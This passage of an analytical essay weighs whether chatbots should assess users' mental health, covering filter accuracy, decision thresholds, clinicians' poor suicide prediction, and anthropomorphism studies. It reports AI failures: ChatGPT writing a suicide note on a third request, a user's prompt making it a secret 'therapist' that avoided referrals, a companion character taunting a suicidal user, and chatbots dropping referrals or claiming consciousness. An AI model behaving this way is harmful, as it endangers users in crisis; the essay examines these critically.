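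| Share of messages that are crises | Verily's filter on Verily's messages | OpenAI's tool on Verily's messages | Verily's filter on NVIDIA's messages | OpenAI's tool on NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as tested) | 99.2% | 99.7% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| 5% | 86.7% | 95.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| 2% | 71.6% | 89.5% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| 1% | 55.6% | 80.9% | 6.6% | 8.1% |
| 0.5% | 38.3% | 67.8% | 3.4% | 4.2% |

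OpenAI's tool does better in the second column because it flags so few messages, but this also means it misses more than half of the crises. Its projected figures are uncertain because they rest on a single false alarm. If crises make up 0.5 percent of messages, the true value could be anywhere from 30 to 95 percent.

Even the bottom row may be optimistic for a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a tenth of the rate in that row. At OpenAI's rate, about 6 percent of the Verily filter's flags would be correct if it performed as it did on Verily's own messages. The filter also looks for other crises, so the real figure should be somewhat higher.

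Specificity in ordinary use is hard to predict. Verily's test was easy in one respect, because 91 percent of its crisis messages stated the danger outright, and "I want to kill myself" is easy to tell apart from a question about insurance. A chatbot also has to deal with song lyrics, horror stories and figures of speech such as "dying of embarrassment". The harmless messages in NVIDIA's collection were probably harder than average, since they too concerned mental health. Most messages to ChatGPT are about things like spreadsheets or recipes, and a decent filter should almost never flag those. A company can learn its filter's specificity only by measuring it on its own traffic.

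Nelson and colleagues conclude that such a filter should not be used without people to check its alerts, because its false alarms would burden too many users who are not in crisis. That rule makes sense if the filter triggers a call to someone's mother, but it is too strict if the filter only shows a helpline banner.

### How sure a chatbot has to be

Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let B be the benefit of acting when the flag is right, let C be the cost of acting when it is wrong, and let p be the probability that it is right. On average, acting brings p × B and costs (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the first amount is larger, which means when

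p > C ÷ (C + B).

Nobody has measured these benefits and harms, so these values are only illustrative. Suppose a correct response does 100 units of good and a needless banner does 1 unit of harm. The company should then show the banner whenever the probability exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 percent. Telling a well person that he seems psychotic might do 20 units of harm, since it could frighten him, insult him or put him off confiding in anyone. The threshold for telling him is then 20 ÷ 120, or about 17 percent.

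A flag with a 12.5 percent chance of being right therefore justifies the banner but not the statement. The statement is even harder to justify for psychosis, where only 6 percent of the flags in the example are right. So a company can reasonably act on flags that are mostly wrong if the action does little harm when the flag is wrong.

These results depend on invented numbers, and the benefit is easy to overestimate. A banner helps only if the person acts on it. If most people in danger ignore it and the average benefit is 5 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 17 percent, and a flag with a 12.5 percent chance of being right no longer justifies even a banner. This could happen if users see so many needless banners that they learn to ignore them.

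The rule also compares each action only with doing nothing. A chatbot that could instead show a banner or suggest a night's sleep needs a further reason to tell someone that he seems psychotic. Suppose that telling him would bring a benefit of 150 if he is ill, 50 more than the gentler response, but would do 19 more harm if he is well. The chatbot should then tell him only if the probability that he is ill is above 19 ÷ (19 + 50), or about 28 percent. If telling him brings no extra benefit, no probability short of certainty justifies it.

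Critics of screening can object that the sum combines gains and losses that fall on different people. In the example, the detector wrongly flags seven well users for each person it correctly flags. Most people would probably give up a second of their time for a stranger in danger, but it is much less obvious that seven people should be told they seem psychotic so that an eighth is told too. Someone who thinks they should not will want a higher threshold than the formula gives.

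### Raising the odds

The 12.5 percent is an average over all flags. A user who writes that he has the tablets in front of him is far more likely to be in danger than one who quotes a sad song. If a detector gives each conversation a score, a company can show a banner at a low score and reserve stronger actions for a high one.

A follow-up question can further raise the probability that a flag is right. In the example, the odds are 1,425 to 9,985, or about 1 to 7. Suppose the chatbot asks the user what he meant, and his answer is nine times as likely from someone in danger as from someone who is well. The odds become 9 to 7, so the probability rises from 12.5 to 56 percent. An equally telling answer would raise the probability for a psychosis flag from 6 to 37 percent. An innocent answer can lower the odds just as quickly, and in most cases it would be enough for the user to explain that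 he was quoting a song he is writing.

Asking also does little harm. If the harm of a needless question is scored at 2, the threshold for asking is about 2 percent, so both flags in the example justify a question. Anthropic's October rule that Opus 5 should avoid safety assessment questions means losing some of the information that asking provides.

A human reviewer can serve as a second check. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult choose a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert. When the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that includes none of the chat. OpenAI concedes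 that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

This arrangement suits an action that does serious harm when it is mistaken. If the harm of a mistaken alert is set at 50, the threshold is 33 percent, well above the probability the detector in the example can reach alone. Reviewers who confirmed 90 percent of the true cases and 10 percent of the false ones would raise the probability to 56 percent. They might do worse, since a short story that triggers a false alert could mislead them too. The arrangement also makes a mistake less harmful, because the user has chosen the contact and ChatGPT warns the user first.

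OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* points out that evidence can also build up over many messages. But a new father or a night-shift nurse might write at four in the morning six nights in a row, so those nights are not six independent pieces of evidence for mania. A detector that multiplied the odds each night as if the evidence were independent would soon give people who are well a near-certain probability of mania.

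Waiting for more evidence can also be dangerous. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute reported on tests of OpenAI's alerts to parents. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent, but none of these conversations triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did. The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

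OpenAI disputes the test. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, a spokesperson said the alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests might have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. If the institute is right, OpenAI's caution spares parents some false alarms, but a teenager who writes plainly about suicide on the first day may need help before the system has weeks of history.

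The institute also found that ChatGPT's teen mode failed to make more than one in four of the warranted crisis referrals. That is harder to excuse than a late alert to a parent, because an unnecessary helpline number does little harm, so a chatbot can offer one on weak evidence.

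## What untrained people and clinicians do in the same position

Anyone can give a worried teenager a helpline number. Critics who say that chatbots lack the expertise to assess people have more than this in mind, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Only people with training in assessing mental health should assess it.
2. General-purpose chatbots do not have this training.
3. So general-purpose chatbots should not assess anyone's mental health.

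The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second is partly true, since companies have tuned their chatbots with clinicians' help but mostly haven't validated them. The first is harder to defend, because untrained people judge one another's mental state all the time. A bartender decides that something more serious than a bad day is troubling a regular. A teacher notices that a talkative boy has gone quiet. If the boy later harms himself, his parents will ask why she said nothing, and they won't excuse her because she isn't a psychologist.

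A critic can reply that "assess" was meant to cover only serious judgements, such as a diagnosis. The first premise is then plausible, but the conclusion is much weaker: a chatbot should not tell the man with the email that he is manic, but it could still ask how he has been sleeping.

The critic can also point out that people blame the teacher because the boy was in her care, and that a chatbot someone opened to fix a spreadsheet has no similar tie to its user. This is a better reply because the critic concedes that training isn't always necessary and argues instead about what untrained people can do and what they have that a chatbot lacks.

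### What people notice without training

In 1997 the Australian psychologist Anthony Jorm and colleagues published a survey of about 2,000 adults' knowledge of mental disorders, which they called mental health literacy. Each adult read a short description of someone with depression or schizophrenia and said what, if anything, was wrong. For depression, 72 percent recognised a mental disorder, but only 39 percent called it depression. For schizophrenia, the figures were 84 and 27 percent. In another Australian survey, published in 2011, about three quarters named depression, about a third named schizophrenia and fewer than one in ten named social phobia.

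Untrained people therefore notice that something is wrong far more often than they can say what it is. This supports treating noticing a problem and naming it as separate acts for chatbots too. But the 1997 survey didn't describe anyone who was well, so it can't show how often the same adults would see an illness in someone who was just tired. It also gave them the relevant facts in one paragraph, while a friend has to pick them out over months from someone who may be hiding them.

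### What short courses teach

Jorm and Betty Kitchener, an educator who had used mental health services herself, created the Mental Health First Aid course in 2000. The standard version takes 12 hours. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of Mental Health First Aid training* (Morgan, Ross and Reavley, 2018) describes its action plan: approach the person, assess and assist with any crisis, listen without judging, give support and information, and encourage the person to seek professional and other help. The founders evidently thought that people who aren't clinicians may assess a crisis.

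Trainees also learn the symptoms of common disorders, but they are not supposed to tell anyone which one they have. Mental Health First Aid, the organisation behind the course in the United States, says that only licensed or otherwise qualified professionals can diagnose, while first aiders notice changes in someone's mood, behaviour, energy or habits and help connect the person to care. Anthropic's rules for Claude make much the same distinction between diagnosing and helping.

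The course teaches that there is no need to avoid asking about suicide for fear of putting the thought in someone's head, and that it is best not to reason with a person who has delusions. Researchers test trainees on both points with true-or-false statements. The second point is relevant if the man with the physics theory is deluded. Ten more messages about the gap in his derivation would then probably achieve nothing, and a chatbot should instead talk with him about his sleep and who could be with him.

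Morgan and colleagues pooled 18 trials of a mental health training course, with 5,936 participants. The course improved trainees' recognition of disorders by 0.22 to 0.52 standard deviations, depending on when researchers measured it. It also increased the amount of help trainees gave to people with mental health problems by 0.23 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trainee would give more help than a randomly chosen untrained person about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the course had no effect. It remained unclear whether the help was any better.

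It is even less clear whether the people trainees try to help benefit. Cochrane's *Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health*, a 2023 review of 21 trials, found only three with usable results on people's mental health six to twelve months later. Together they showed little or no effect, and the reviewers had so little confidence in the data that they drew no conclusion. *Mental health first aid training works*, published in Pursuit by the University of Melbourne, where Morgan and colleagues work, defends the course. It warns that doubts of this kind could mislead the public about well-researched benefits and put people off the training. Both sides can be right about their own evidence, since the benefits that researchers have measured well are mostly to trainees' knowledge and confidence.

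Suicide "gatekeeper" courses are shorter and narrower. They train people who meet many others in daily life, such as teachers, coaches and police officers. In the best-known course, Question, Persuade, Refer, trainees learn to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* (von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues, 2026) followed people who took a free Dutch version lasting about an hour. The 9,182 participants included health workers, teachers, parents and casino staff. Their self-rated knowledge and confidence rose sharply, and the gains had lasted among those who answered again three months later. The study had no untrained comparison group. Some participants found it easier to talk about suicide afterwards, but they also met young people who refused help, or found little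 help available.

Evidence that gatekeeper training changes what people do is mixed. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* reports large gains in knowledge among 427 participants but only a small rise in helping behaviour. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers' cognitions and behaviours* describes a trial in which trained school staff had more contact with students than untrained staff did, but questioned fewer potentially suicidal students and referred fewer to services. Referral also depends on services being available. Quinnett (2023), who works for the institute behind the best-known course, concedes in *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program* that they are often missing or understaffed.

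These courses weaken the first premise, because their designers consider one to twelve hours enough training to notice, ask and refer. Current chatbots almost certainly know the material, but knowing it was never the main difficulty for people, who learn the signs and then often don't ask. Similarly, the models that Rein and colleagues tested recognised a crisis but left out the help. A company also can't cite the courses as proof that its chatbot does users any good, because researchers have barely shown that the courses themselves do people any good.

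### How well clinicians predict suicide

Experts are not much better than chance at predicting whether a person will attempt suicide, which is an important judgement. This weakens the argument that expertise is what entitles someone to assess, because that argument assumes experts are clearly better at it.

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research. Each study followed people over time to see whether factors such as depression, hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt predicted later suicidal thoughts or behaviors. These factors predicted them only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over that period. In a summary for psychologists, Franklin and Ribeiro write that random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time and that no known risk factor does much better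 than 60 percent.

This result is weaker evidence against clinicians than it seems. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time over about ten years, whereas a psychiatrist combines many facts and usually wants to know about the coming days.

*Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, by Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, pooled 22,499 predictions by clinicians about patients treated in hospital, mostly after self-harm. Follow-up lasted between one month and two years. The clinicians' sensitivity was 31 percent, so they missed about seven in ten of the patients who harmed themselves again. Their specificity was 85 percent. Of the patients they rated as high risk, 22 percent went on to harm themselves, compared with 11 percent of the others. The ratings thus identified a group with twice the risk, but a hospital that gave follow-up care only to this group would leave out most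 of the people who needed it.

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared clinicians' estimates with other sources of information about 1,818 psychiatric patients in a Boston emergency department. The clinician in charge estimated how likely each patient was to attempt suicide, and the patient answered questions on a tablet for about 25 minutes. A statistical model then turned each source into a prediction. The table shows the area under the curve, which is the chance that a patient who later attempted suicide had a higher risk score than one who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect prediction.

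| Source of the prediction | Attempt within one month | Attempt within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's own answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and health records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The patients' answers predicted more than the clinicians' estimates did, and adding those estimates to the answers and records made almost no difference. But the study was unfair to the clinicians in one way, because they had to estimate what would happen if the patient went untreated, and these patients were in a hospital. If a clinician rightly feared for a patient and the hospital then helped her, the clinician's estimate would be counted as a mistake. About a third of the patients also did not complete the later surveys.

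*Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a study in which clinicians reached 0.73 for suicide attempts but only 0.55 for deaths. According to *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items*, standard questions from risk scales did no better than the overall impressions of clinicians and patients, so replacing judgement with a checklist isn't an obvious improvement.

Software has not solved the problem of predicting suicide either. Franklin and Ribeiro hoped that machine learning would, and cited an early system with about 90 percent accuracy. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) have since reviewed 53 studies of such systems, covering 35 million records, in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. They found that between 6 and 17 percent of the high-risk flags were right, and judged the systems no better than the old scales.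 They estimate that in the general population, about one flag in a thousand would correctly predict a suicide within a year. These systems worked mainly from health records. A chatbot with a person's own words might do better, but nobody has shown that it does.

Researchers also disagree about how accurate a prediction has to be. Woodford and colleagues call clinicians' predictions too inaccurate to be useful, with 22 percent of positive predictions correct, while Nock and colleagues describe rates above 20 to 30 percent as good enough to act on. They differ partly because the Boston model missed far fewer people, and partly because the accuracy needed depends on whether a positive prediction leads to a follow-up call or a locked ward.

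### What the training is good for

In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) argue that better methods won't solve the problem of predicting suicide, because suicide is rare and intentions can change within hours. They estimate that among patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, clinicians would raise about 77 false alarms for every suicide they correctly predicted over a year. For predictions about a single day, the figure is about 4,600. A chatbot that tried to predict whether a user will die by suicide tonight would be making a single-day prediction, which is much harder than the one-year prediction that clinicians already can't make reliably.

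Some researchers argue that clinicians should still ask about suicide, to understand what is driving the crisis and what the person needs, and should match the care to how severe the suicidal thoughts are now. They compare this with chest pain, which doctors treat according to how serious it looks, without first calculating who will die. One method, which takes about ten minutes, begins by asking the patient to tell the story of the moment when he was closest to suicide. At a mental health service in Australia that replaced risk categories with a similar approach, 35 percent fewer people returned after a further attempt, though other changes may have contributed.

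So training matters for skills other than prediction. A clinician knows how to keep such a conversation going, can draw up a safety plan with the patient, and can judge whether he is still able to make decisions for himself. The poor results also apply only to predicting the future. A psychiatrist may be very good at recognizing that a patient is psychotic today, even if she can't predict whether he will attempt suicide next month.

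It is unreasonable to require a chatbot to predict suicide before it may respond to someone who mentions it, because psychiatrists can't meet that standard either. But clinicians' failure to predict suicide is not evidence that a chatbot is competent. The woman who wrote that her family would be better off without her needs someone to ask what she meant and then help her, and clinicians have learned to do both.

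### The Goldwater rule

Psychiatrists also accept that expertise isn't enough to assess someone they have never met. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the roughly 2,400 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, and some offered diagnoses. Goldwater lost the election, sued the magazine and won $75,000 in punitive damages. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater rule. Under the rule, members may explain psychiatric matters to the public in general terms, but they may not give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak.

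The American Psychiatric Association widened its Goldwater rule in March 2017, soon after Donald Trump took office. The rule now covers professional comments on a public figure's behaviour or speech, even those that stop short of a diagnosis. Critics such as the psychiatrist Bandy Lee, who edited *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump* that year, argued that psychiatrists have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous leader. Defenders of the rule replied that diagnoses from a distance are unreliable, stigmatise patients with the same condition, and let doctors present political opinions as medicine. In 2018 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and two colleagues argued that an interview isn't essential, because people often present themselves favourably in interviews, and a long public record combined with reports from people who know the person can be at least as informative.

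It seems right to apply the rule to chatbots, at least for diagnosis. If a psychiatrist with twenty years' experience may not diagnose a senator from his speeches, a chatbot shouldn't diagnose a stranger from his emails either. The woman who asks whether she has bipolar disorder has given permission, but the chatbot can't examine her. It can't examine the man with the email either, and he hasn't given permission.

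But the rule covers what psychiatrists say publicly. A chatbot's remark goes only to the user, so it can't humiliate him in public. The rule also doesn't stop a psychiatrist from asking an agitated stranger on a train whether he is all right. Anthropic's ban on diagnosis by Opus 5 resembles the older version of the rule, and its ban on claims about anyone's mental state by the Fable models resembles the wider version. The wider version makes more sense for a psychiatrist on television than for a chatbot in a private conversation, where the user can respond.

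Lilienfeld's argument only weakly supports letting a chatbot assess a user. A user who has written to it every day for a year has left a long record, but that record contains only what he chose to type, whereas a politician's includes film of him losing his temper and memoirs by people who worked for him.

### Where the comparison with a friend fails

A friend of the man with the physics theory would know what he is usually like. The theory would worry the friend if the man were a cautious accountant who had never mentioned physics, but not if he got excited about an idea every spring and forgot it by May. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has some of this history, but the man may have used it only for tax questions and never told it anything about himself.

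The friend can also see and hear him, and would notice if he had worn the same shirt for a week or left his dinner untouched. Some chatbots can listen to a user's voice or look through a phone's camera, but these features don't help when the user only types.

The friend and the chatbot differ even more in what they can do afterwards. The friend can ring at noon, drive over, call the man's wife or hide the laptop until morning. He doesn't have to be sure straight away, because he will get another look. A chatbot usually has to wait for the man to write again, and the man can close the window if he dislikes the question. Since the chatbot may not get a second chance, it has reason to raise a concern earlier than a friend would, and to direct the man to someone who can check on him.

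People who misjudge a friend's mental health have to face him the following week, and a teacher who misjudges a pupil's has to explain herself to the head teacher. Knowing this makes them careful about what they say and gives them a reason to find out whether they were right. If a chatbot wrongly suggests to a healthy man that he is losing touch with reality, he may stop using it, and the company may never learn of the mistake.

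A chatbot's errors are also more likely to be repeated, both across conversations and across users. Suppose three friends each have a 40 percent chance of missing the signs. If they judge independently, all three will miss them about 6 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Real friends talk to one another, so the true figure would be higher. But three conversations with the same chatbot are hardly independent, because whatever misled the model in the first will probably mislead it in the others. And while a bartender who thinks that everyone who hears God's voice is psychotic insults a few customers a year, a model with that tendency would insult religious users in every country where the company sells it.

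A company can at least correct such an error for all its users at once. OpenAI's October 2025 update changed how ChatGPT responded to distress for everyone who used it, but there is no similar way to change how all bartenders respond. The danger of a shared error therefore depends largely on whether the company looks for it.

These differences partly support the critic's better reply. A friend is entitled to say "you don't sound like yourself" largely because he knows how the man usually sounds. A chatbot that used those words would be pretending to a closeness it may not have. It can still say that three hours of sleep a night for a week is very little, because it doesn't need to have known the man before to say so.

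### What people tell a chatbot and nobody else

A chatbot also has advantages over a friend. It can consult the exact words of a long conversation that a friend would remember only as an impression. It is available at four in the morning, when the friend is asleep and the man is about to press send. Some people also tell it things they tell nobody else.

That last advantage could matter a great deal. Teismann and colleagues report that about 50 to 60 percent of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell anyone else about them. People seem to find it easier to tell a machine. Nock and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients were often more willing to reveal sensitive matters to a computer questionnaire than to a clinician.

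Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American and former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had moved in with her parents, who knew she was anxious and depressed and had found her a therapist and doctors. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, the friend looked through her laptop and found that she had told ChatGPT. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the log, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages. Most of it concerns ordinary things like recipes, job applications and names for a puppy, but she had also used a prompt from Reddit to make the chatbot act as a therapist called Harry. The television station WKBW reports that the prompt included instructions to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals.

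When one user told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help, emergency contacts and the number of the US crisis line. It refused twice when she asked it to write a suicide note, but the third time it wrote the letter that she left for her parents.

ChatGPT had therefore responded to the danger, and the failure came afterwards. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide-prevention charity and read the log for NPR, thought it had answered Rottenberg's requests without necessarily responding to her state of mind. Whiteside would first have asked what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day and what happened just before they came. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. "Talk to a therapist" was poor advice because Rottenberg already had one and was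 hiding her suicidal thoughts from that person. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, also objects that the chatbot never carried out a risk assessment. Such assessments predict suicide badly, so one would probably not have revealed what was going to happen, but the questions might have got Rottenberg talking.

Reiley told Chatterjee (2026), in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress, and that "she might be alive today". Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused the death. In her New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), she acknowledges that the chatbot, called Harry, gave much good advice but argues that it catered to her daughter's impulse to hide the worst.

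Rottenberg's case shows that a general-purpose chatbot can be the only one a person tells about suicidal thoughts, but not that the chatbot kept her from telling others. About half of people with such thoughts tell nobody, so she might have stayed silent without it. This is also a single case that became known because she died. Someone who told a chatbot the same things, rang the crisis line and recovered would have no reason to publish the log, so cases like this can't show whether chatbots save more people than they harm. The chatbot was ChatGPT as it was in 2024 and early 2025, and experts told Chatterjee that chatbots have become much safer since.

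Defenders can cite the case to show why a chatbot must respond to danger, since nobody else knew. Critics can cite it to show that a chatbot can make it easier for people to keep their distress from others. The critics may well be right, but their point supports a chatbot that does more to bring in another person, rather than one that ignores what people tell it. If the chatbot had ignored Rottenberg, Rottenberg would have had no response from anyone.

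OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which can alert a friend the user has named, is an attempt to do this. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it was a step in the right direction, but a small one, because users must choose to set it up and can avoid it by opening another account. She would prefer a trained crisis counsellor to join the conversation. A counsellor would provide the skill and follow-up that a chatbot lacks, but a woman who had asked for secrecy might stop writing when a stranger joined.

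A chatbot could also simply help the user tell someone, which needs no new feature. Whiteside faulted ChatGPT for not helping Rottenberg find a way to tell her therapist or her parents. Rottenberg had already used it to edit her cover letters, and it could have offered to help her write two sentences to her therapist.

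## How seeing the chatbot as a person changes the effect of its judgement

Sophie Rottenberg's mother faulted ChatGPT for never carrying out a risk assessment, a complaint people usually make about clinicians. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, such as concern or understanding, to something that is not human.

Both sides of the dispute treat the chatbot as a person. A defender who writes that Claude "noticed and was worried" is describing a friend, while a critic who objects that it "is not qualified" is describing a clinician without qualifications. Some people try to avoid both comparisons by calling it "only a detector", like a smoke alarm. Each of these descriptions implies different rules about what the chatbot may say to the man with the email.

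### A friend, a clinician or a detector

A friend needs no training to tell someone "I'm worried about you". But a friend knows the person and can visit, and a chatbot that says the same thing is also claiming to have feelings. Some users already believe that chatbots are conscious. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm linked to chatbots, 102 of which involved delusions. The most common theme in those 102 was a belief that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 46.1 percent. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one rater noted that GPT-4o had claimed consciousness and told the user to "stay with me", while another noted that GPT-5 avoided such claims. A user who thinks the chatbot is alive could take an expression of worry as further proof.

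A chatbot that acts as a friend may also stop referring the user to anyone else. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots suggested help at first, but Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the subject after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept suggesting it through nearly all ten. Some chatbots presented themselves as the user's support. After one refusal, for example, Claude Opus 5 answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Chatbots that kept suggesting outside help for longer presented themselves this way less often, with a correlation of −0.80.

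The chatbot did ask about the user's safety in the same reply, and Nepal and colleagues don't conclude that more persistence is always better. But a good friend would ask why she won't call anyone. Chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies, and in only 2 percent of those did they ask what was stopping the user from getting it. The researchers used no system prompts, so the apps may behave differently.

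Silence about the man's state is not necessarily safe, because he may send the email while the chatbot says nothing. Yet seeing the chatbot as an unqualified clinician implies that it should keep quiet. It also suggests making the chatbot act more like a clinician, but a professional role guarantees very little. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a test in which a companion character called Therapist talked with a simulated middle-aged man. When he disclosed passive suicidal thoughts, the character spoke of "disappointment" and taunted him about his drinking. A real user might have taken this for a professional opinion.

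Thinking of the chatbot as a detector suits the helpline banner well, because nobody needs to take a detector's alarm personally. A detector can also work without announcing anything to the user. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers supplied a model with a score for how delusional a simulated user's language was. In their example, the model's reply then stopped endorsing the user's belief that others were persecuting him and offered support instead.

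If a chatbot spends six hours helping someone with his physics and then warns him about his mental health in the same voice, he will probably hear the warning as a remark from whoever has been helping him. Even a scripted message can sound personal. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) collects complaints from users who experienced automatic safety replies as rejection, and some spoke of having to "fight with AI to get empathy". These complaints can't show how common the reaction is.

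### ELIZA

People were already responding to chatbots as if they were human in the 1960s. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of ELIZA, a program that searched a typed sentence for keywords and turned it into a question or comment. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman writes that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time, and ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. The program did not understand what depression was, but its reply stated the boyfriend's opinion as fact, and the woman agreed.

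Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the chatbot ELIZA for months, but when she tried it, she soon asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. This alarmed Weizenbaum, and in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he argued that there are jobs computers should not do even if they can.

ELIZA's sympathy and judgement were both empty. But when a current chatbot such as Claude tells the man that three hours of sleep is very little, it is using what he wrote, and it may be right whether or not anything in the machine resembles worry. Showing that its concern is fake therefore does not show that its judgement is wrong.

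### How much weight people give it

A chatbot's opinion of someone can help or hurt them only if they take it seriously. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) comes closest to testing this. An AI inferred participants' traits from how they communicated at work, and the participants compared its ratings with their own. In 24 percent of 411 comparisons, they looked for a middle ground. One participant decided that the AI was right and admitted "underestimating how much I speak". Seeing examples of their own behaviour helped change people's minds. But people can accept that they talk a lot more easily than that they may be losing touch with reality.

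In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for an imaginary patient and then heard an AI's recommendation. They changed their answer 45.7 percent of the time when the AI disagreed and 1.2 percent when it agreed. A voice with breaths and hesitations had no detectably different effect from a flat, mechanical one, although the listeners could easily tell the two apart.

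Friendliness doesn't seem to add much either. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. An assistant then argued against the experts' budget, either neutrally or with praise and emojis. Some versions also explained the assistant's points through the participant's job or hobbies. The neutral version without personal references shifted people's confidence most. In every version, most of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

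*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how human a chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it. The table shows how much average ratings changed, on a seven-point scale, when the researchers raised a trait from its lowest level to its highest.

| Trait of the chatbot | How human it seemed | Trust |
|---|---|---|
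| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | No detectable effect | +2.3 |
| Showing that it understands the user's feelings | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Seeming to share the user's feelings | +0.5 | No detectable effect |

If this finding carries over to mental health, saying "I'm worried about you" would make a chatbot seem more human but not much more believable. The participants were mostly students, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported a psychiatric disorder.

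Facts about the user may matter more than tone. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that used the person's context changed decisions and raised people's average rating of its influence from 4.46 to 5.20. Matching its style to the person had no detectable effect on how people saw the AI. Yazan and colleagues found that a tailored assistant persuaded people less, which seems to conflict with this result. But their assistant discussed flood barriers using analogies from people's unrelated hobbies, whereas the man's short nights are highly relevant to his email.

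The effect of competence suggests that people would believe a chatbot more if it called itself a psychiatrist, but none of these experiments tested this. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, 53 percent of 500 people said they would question their own clinician's assessment if an AI that was right 80 percent of the time disagreed with it.

A disclaimer may not reduce a chatbot's influence much. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), labelling a text as AI-generated lowered trust by only about 0.15 points. The title of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) states a similar result for chatbots that flatter. People also misjudge how they will respond. Before a trial of AI-generated and human therapist feedback for social anxiety, 74 percent of participants expected to find human feedback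 more credible. Participants' symptoms afterwards were comparable whichever kind they received or thought they had received.

Some people dismiss a machine's opinion entirely. One participant in *Rewriting the Self* (2026) didn't care what an AI thought of their feelings "because it doesn't think".

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite older research in which people resisted contrary evidence more when firmly committed to a belief. The man with the theory is firmly committed to it, but an anxious student who already wonders whether something is wrong with her may accept the first label a chatbot offers. A mistaken remark could therefore affect a well user more than a correct one affects a manic user.

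### What a label can do

Most research on diagnostic labels concerns how people see others. *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 945 participants judged people with borderline mental health problems. When the description included a diagnosis, participants more often thought the person needed professional treatment. There was some evidence that they also felt more empathy, but they may have seen the person as less in control and less likely to recover.

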